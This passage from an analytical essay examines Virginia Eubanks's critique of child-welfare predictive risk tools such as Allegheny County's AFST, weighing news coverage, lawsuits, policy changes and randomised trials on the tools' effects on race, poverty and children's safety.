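He was right that Tolley had misread the proposal, but part of her worry remains. A researcher whose model rates a baby as being in great danger has to decide whether to tell anyone. If social workers find out and intervene, they may prevent the harm, which would make the prediction look wrong. If nobody tells them, the study comes uncomfortably close to what Tolley feared, even with ordinary services still running.

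Eubanks was due to discuss these questions with Dare at the national museum in Wellington on 18 March 2019. *Are we automating inequality in Aotearoa?* (2019) announced them as joint leaders of a panel on how New Zealand could use data responsibly. Dare was one of the two people who had approved the tool Eubanks was criticising. A first event, without Dare, was to take place in Auckland on the afternoon of 15 March, the day a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch. It is unclear whether either event went ahead. Eubanks gave RNZ a radio interview, *Professor Virginia Eubanks* (2019), on 17 March, and on 22 March she spoke at a workshop in Australia co-hosted by the University of Queensland.

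The idea has since come back. On 24 March 2026, Information for Practice listed an article from The Conversation, *Child protection workers are under pressure in NZ. Can predictive modelling help?* The article discusses what social workers, who are "under more strain than ever", could gain from using predictive models more actively, and what the dangers would be.

### The Associated Press investigation and Oregon

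In spring 2022 the AP published an investigation of child-welfare algorithms, which the local outlet WHYY ran as *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. The American Civil Liberties Union had found that agencies in at least 26 states and Washington, D.C., had considered such tools, and that at least 11 had used them. The AP focused on Allegheny County and obtained Carnegie Mellon University research on the racial effects of the county's tool. The research also found that social workers disagreed with the tool's scores about a third of the time, which helps the county in its old argument with Eubanks because it suggests that staff were not just following the scores.

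The county called the research "hypothetical" and published a list of corrections on 9 May. According to the county, the Carnegie Mellon researchers also objected to parts of the AP's account of their work. The AP article does not mention Eubanks, but it reports one of her main objections, attributing it to unnamed critics who say that a program built on "data mostly collected about poor people" has too much influence over families. Many people were making that argument by then, so the AP could have heard it from any of them.

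On 19 May, Oregon's Department of Human Services told its staff by email that hotline workers would stop using its Safety at Screening Tool at the end of June. The state had introduced the tool in 2018 and modelled it on Allegheny's. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, report that the department described the change as a way to reduce disparities in which families the state investigates. A spokesman would not say what the disparities were, but said that officials had long been considering a new process and that the old algorithm would not work with it.

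Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, had contacted the department after the AP's story to ask about racial bias. He said he was glad the department was taking his concerns seriously. Given the timing, the story and Wyden's inquiry probably had some effect, perhaps by speeding up a change already under discussion. Neither Wyden nor the officials the AP quoted mentioned Eubanks.

Oregon's model used only the child-welfare agency's own records, leaving out the kind of data from other services that Eubanks had objected to in Pittsburgh. Its designers also added a "fairness correction" for race. The state still dropped the tool, and these choices would not have fully satisfied Eubanks, because poor families can also be overrepresented in child-welfare records.

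Oregon continued to score families. It switched to Structured Decision Making, in which a worker goes through a standard set of questions about the family. About two thirds of states use some version of this to assess risk, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024). The county argues that critics should compare its model with these manual tools, which can also be biased. That is a fair demand, and it applies to Eubanks, who compared the AFST mostly with an ideal of how a county might treat poor parents.

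The AP listed Illinois among the jurisdictions that had dropped plans for predictive models over similar problems, but did not quote an official there. California studied a statewide tool for years before abandoning the idea in 2019. A spokesman said the state had examined how the tool might affect racial equity and that the findings "resulted in the state ceasing exploration". This is the clearest official reason given in any of the American cases. California made the decision a year after Eubanks's book came out, so she could have had some influence on the discussion, but nothing in the spokesman's statement suggests that she did.

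Los Angeles County went ahead with its own tool, which flags high-risk cases among open investigations. In the first months of a trial in Lancaster, nearly half the investigations it flagged involved Black children, who made up 22% of the city's children. The comparison is rough because the tool could flag only children already under investigation, and the AP did not report what share of them were Black.

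### The Justice Department and the tool in 2026

The AP's influence on the federal government is easier to trace. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division cited the AP's investigation when they urged people to file formal complaints about the AFST, according to two sources in a report carried by WESA (2023). Several complaints followed in autumn 2022. The lawyers were concerned about disability, which was not central to Eubanks's case against the tool.

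One complaint was on behalf of Andrew and Lauren Hackney. Lauren has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and Andrew has lasting damage from a stroke. In autumn 2021 their baby daughter was refusing her bottles, and they took her to hospital on their doctor's advice. She recovered, but the county took her into custody when she was seven months old. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, says that when they asked how to get her back, a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." Frank also says that the Justice Department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment to the ABA Journal.

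The legal argument is about which variables the model uses. Robyn Powell, a law professor who specialises in the rights of disabled parents, told the journal that the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids public bodies to use screening criteria that single out disabled people. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who developed the AFST with Vaithianathan, answered that its variables do include parents' mental health and substance use, and that she knew of no risk assessment, computerised or manual, that ignores them. Her answer shows that the practice is normal but doesn't settle whether it is legal. If Powell is right, the manual tools have the same legal problem.

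The caseworker's alleged remark is also hard to reconcile with the county's rule that scores stay within call screening. Either somebody shared the Hackneys' score or the caseworker was talking about something else. KTVZ reported that officials have refused to tell the couple their score, so the couple cannot check. Even a high score would explain only why the county opened an investigation. The county says the tool played no part in the separate decision to take the child.

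The Hackneys sued on 29 February 2024. WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter* lists the defendants as the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors. Wexler's group, NCCPR (2026), reported on 7 April 2026 that a federal judge had refused to dismiss the case. If it goes to trial, lawyers may finally get to question county staff about how they used the score. NCCPR also doubts that the Justice Department is still investigating, but says it does not know.

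Federal policy has meanwhile moved in favour of these tools. The Administration for Children and Families, which oversees child-welfare funding, promoted them in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026). It argued that manual assessments of the kind Oregon adopted take too long and have "minimal predictive accuracy". In June 2026 it offered states $6 million to pilot predictive models. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) noted the Justice Department's scrutiny of Allegheny County and quoted the head of the Child Welfare League of America, who thought the tools could be useful but would not fix every cause of poor decisions.

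FREOPP, a think tank that supports the tools, reports that Los Angeles has extended its model countywide and that Idaho has a statewide one. Allegheny County still uses the AFST and now advises other governments on whether to build their own tools.

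## What did fairness researchers take from Eubanks, and did their tests bear out the criticism?

Many fairness researchers, who study how algorithms treat different groups of people, cite Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* in a single sentence. Fewer have taken up her questions about what a model should predict, what families think of it and whether anyone should build it. Economists and computer scientists have also tested the AFST and similar tools in offices that use them, and their results are more favorable to the tools than her book suggests. There is the least evidence on the comparison that matters most to her, between poor families and richer ones.

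### What researchers cite her for

*Scaling the Queue* (2026), on sorting complaints to New York City's government, cites Eubanks in passing, as is typical. Its summary of earlier work credits her with documenting that automated systems "frequently reproduce the disadvantages of those they purport to serve", and mentions the digital poorhouse. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) explains how online prices and interest rates can end up higher for poorer customers, then cites her for the warning that "algorithms could have many effects that 'punish the poor'". None of her three cases is about shops or lenders, so the citation supports only the general idea.

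In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) cite Eubanks's argument that child-welfare tools "oversample the poor and present a fundamentally flawed approach". They asked four parents and eight social workers or social-work students what would make such a tool fair, using invented cases based on Allegheny's data. One question was whether the model should know that a family had used public assistance. Participants wanted equal error rates in two thirds of their answers about this and four other characteristics, including race. Fewer answers favoured having the model ignore the characteristic or flag the same share of each group. Twelve people are too few to represent affected families, but the study treated public assistance, like race, as a possible source of unfairness.

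In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all. They held seven workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents with experience of the system. Of the 32 who answered a survey question, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes and five agreed. One participant, a former foster youth who now ran a private agency, said that six open cases meant the agency had failed to help the family six times: "It's measuring the system." Others suggested giving money directly to families, or using the data to judge agencies. Stapleton and colleagues found 13 participants through an organisation for affected parents, so the group may have been more critical than most. It also included the kinds of people whose views Eubanks had found missing from debates about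 fair algorithms.

Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, want developers to ask early what they should not build. They reviewed 774 uses of AI to learn how to spot ideas that need more accuracy than the data can support. They cite Eubanks, with three other sources, for the claim that criticism of child-maltreatment models led to "a shift toward lower-risk, preventive systems". Allegheny County doesn't fit this well, because it added a preventive programme and kept the AFST. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a similar shift among researchers in human-computer interaction, who increasingly propose tools that help caseworkers see a family's strengths, though agencies may still buy something else.

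### Equal risk, unequal scores

Researchers can test three of Eubanks's claims about the AFST. She argues that records of public services raise poor families' scores, that the model predicts official attention as well as harm, and that staff need the freedom to disagree with it. The first two are easiest to understand with made-up numbers.

Suppose a county receives reports about 1,000 families who use public clinics and benefits, and 1,000 who pay for similar help privately. In each group, a child will come to serious harm in 100 families, so the true risk is 10%. Nurses and caseworkers see the first group often. The county therefore finds out about 80 of those 100 cases and removes the children. In the second group it finds out about only 40. (Assume that it never removes a child by mistake.)

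A model trained on removals will assign an 8% risk to a family with public records and a 4% risk to a family without them. If the county investigates everyone above 5%, it will visit the first family and not the second, although their children are in equal danger. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the problem, because the model's predictions match the removal rates. The mistake also hurts children in the richer group, where the county misses 60 cases instead of 20.

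If the model did not use the public records, it would give both families 6%. That would treat them equally but still understate the danger, because removals miss so much of the harm. Other variables, such as neighbourhood, might also indicate which group a family belongs to. To find the bias, researchers need a measure of harm that the agency does not control, such as injuries treated in hospital.

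The county has accepted part of this argument. The first AFST also predicted whether somebody would report the family again, and the county changed what the model predicts in December 2018. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains in its review of research that a new report could reflect things other than serious abuse. Removal is a better proxy because it requires a judge's order, but it still depends on officials noticing the family.

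When a high score brings help, missing records can keep people from getting it. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes a tool that Allegheny County built to score homeless people from their records of jail, health care and other services, without the usual interview. Someone who has stayed away from those services could look less needy than they are. Interviews can also miss need, because people may not tell a stranger about their lives. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found in *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* that workers in Toronto kept updating a client's record as the client told them more. A score based on one day's record could soon be out of date.

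### Do high scores go with harm?

In 2018, Chouldechova and other researchers working on the AFST described its validation and a fairness audit. An internal county report the next year found that, given one child who was later removed from home and one who was not, the model scored the removed child higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But this tests the model only against removals. In 2020 Vaithianathan, who led the tool's design, and colleagues reported in *JAMA Pediatrics* that high scores were also associated with injuries treated in hospital.

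Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found the same pattern with a similar tool in Colorado. They looked at families whose scores workers had never seen, so the scores could not have affected what happened to them. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of kinds linked to maltreatment, across racial and income groups. The scores therefore measure more than official attention. They could still be too high for poor families, because scores can rise with harm within each group even if one group's scores are all inflated, as in the example above. The hospital measure may also be biased against poor families, because it includes emergency visits that earlier treatment might have prevented, and some parents can't get that treatment.

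Grimon and Mills also tested what happens when workers use the tool. From November 2020 to March 2022, they randomly divided reported families in a large Colorado county, with a total of 4,681 children, into two groups. The team deciding whether to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 for one group but not for the other. Workers did not have to look at the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of cases.

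Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The share of reports that workers investigated stayed the same, so they seem to have chosen better which reports to investigate. They didn't simply pick the reports with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that a quick summary of a family's past left them more time to consider what had changed. The improvement on a broader index of harm was small, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 22 if the tool did nothing. Even so, the trial is serious evidence against the view that such tools only harm families.

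The Colorado trial is less useful as a test of the AFST. The county was 92% white and fairly prosperous, and no score made an investigation the default. The model relied mostly on the child-welfare agency's own records, so the trial hardly tested Eubanks's complaint about data from other public services. The model's accuracy does give her some support, because it scored 0.76, slightly better than the AFST on the same scale, with fewer kinds of data. It also learned from many more cases, so the comparison is imperfect, but it raises the question of how much Allegheny County gains from its wider collection of records.

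In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a second randomised trial, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. When supervisors could see scores, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Fewer new reports of maltreatment followed. That drop could partly reflect the foster placements rather than improved safety, because people can't report problems in a home where the child no longer lives.

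Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found smaller effects in a western county where a technical limit meant only morning meetings could display the score. In about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, teams with scores investigated slightly fewer low-risk families, while decisions about higher-risk families did not change. The effect faded over time, and a tool that staff gradually stop responding to is unlikely to do much harm but is also hard to justify. They name Eubanks among sceptics who see prediction as an "attempt to solve deeper problems with the use of technology".

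### Race and workers' judgement

Carnegie Mellon research reported by the AP in 2022 found that the AFST alone would have sent investigators to two thirds of Black children and about half of other children. Workers narrowed the gap by overruling some scores. After the county sent the researchers updated data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* and reached the same main conclusion.

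In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) object that the AFST was not designed to work without people. Two of them built the tool. They compare decisions before and after the county introduced it. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool cut this gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

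These results can both be true because the Carnegie Mellon researchers compared the tool alone with workers using it, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers using it with workers who had no score. Together they suggest that racial gaps were smaller when workers used the tool than when either workers or the tool decided alone. Eubanks was right to worry about workers losing their discretion, but the old human-run system she preferred was more unequal.

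According to Grimon and Mills, an earlier evaluation by Stanford researchers also found smaller racial gaps after the tool was introduced, but less clear effects on children's welfare. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) acknowledges that its before-and-after methods are less robust than a randomised trial. Dalton, the county official whom Eubanks had quoted on biased data, still concedes that the data are biased but told StateScoop that "these tools actually help our workers make less biased decisions than gut alone". Most of the field evidence on race supports Dalton's claim.

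Rittenhouse and colleagues also report fewer mistakes for both Black and white children. This finding is less secure because they judge each decision by whether officials later removed the child. An investigation makes removal more likely, so a high score can help cause the removal that makes it appear correct.

Workers can catch some of the software's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, used a technical fault that had shown AFST screeners some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. They did this even though the county told them little about how the AFST worked, according to research cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). Screeners made a group game of working it out.

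The evidence is less clear on how much freedom workers should have. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring investigations above a certain score would have made decisions in Colorado worse and less equal. But in Allegheny, the racial gap narrowed most among high-risk reports, where the AFST makes investigation the default. A default can narrow a gap by leading screeners to investigate more families from the group they used to investigate less often. That is fairer between races, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the county already investigates too many families.

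*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of the AFST by the ACLU with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, examined choices in the tool's design. According to the ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, the tool could give a household a higher risk label if a disabled person lived there. The auditors found other designs that might discriminate less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They asked the county and the developers for comment but got no reply. Their result supports Eubanks's argument that people put their values into a model when they design it. It also suggests that a better design could remove some of the harm, which is a more hopeful conclusion than hers.

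### Poor families

Smaller racial gaps do not prove that a tool treats poor families fairly. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers in Colorado protected low-income and Hispanic children from the extra investigations that following the score alone would have caused. This supports Eubanks's suspicion of the score, but not her expectation of what happens when people use it. The gap in harm between low-income and other children roughly halved when workers had the tool, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

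Haim and Vaithianathan summarise research on tools that agencies use once an investigation has begun. In one state, investigations of poorer families rose in some counties, while gaps narrowed in others. A nationwide study of 121 counties found smaller racial gaps but a possible increase in interventions with poor families. This is the best evidence for Eubanks's fear, though it concerns a different stage of the process from the one she wrote about.

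Eubanks's specific claim about public-service records is still unresolved. The field studies compare decisions made with and without a score, so they don't show what those records contribute to the score. Testing that would require running the model with and without the records, then checking both sets of scores against hospital data on injuries.

### What accuracy cannot settle

Even a perfectly accurate score would not settle whether a county should keep years of records on people because they once needed help. The auditors of the AFST complained that some of its predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on a family (quoted in HRDAG, 2023). A past event may predict future harm and still be something a parent should be able to leave behind. How much weight to give that is a moral question, but the Colorado trial makes it harder to answer in Eubanks's favour. If the trial's results hold elsewhere,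 more children may be injured in a county that refuses to use a score.

In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) look at Eubanks's objection to triage. They cite her for the point that under a strict ranking "lower-ranked categories may be excluded altogether from receiving resources". They set aside errors in the scores and examine the effects of ranking itself, using figures on people in Toronto's shelters. If the city had homes for 5% of them and housed families before single adults, 5.5% of refugees would get a home, compared with 4.4% of everyone else, because refugees are more likely to be in families.

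An official may find a gap of about one percentage point acceptable, but to a person in the slower queue it means that refugees have a 26% better chance. If the city reserved 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults, the difference would fall to 13%. Better predictions would not remove the difference, because it comes from the decision about who goes first. Under either rule, about 95% of the people in the shelters would still have no home.
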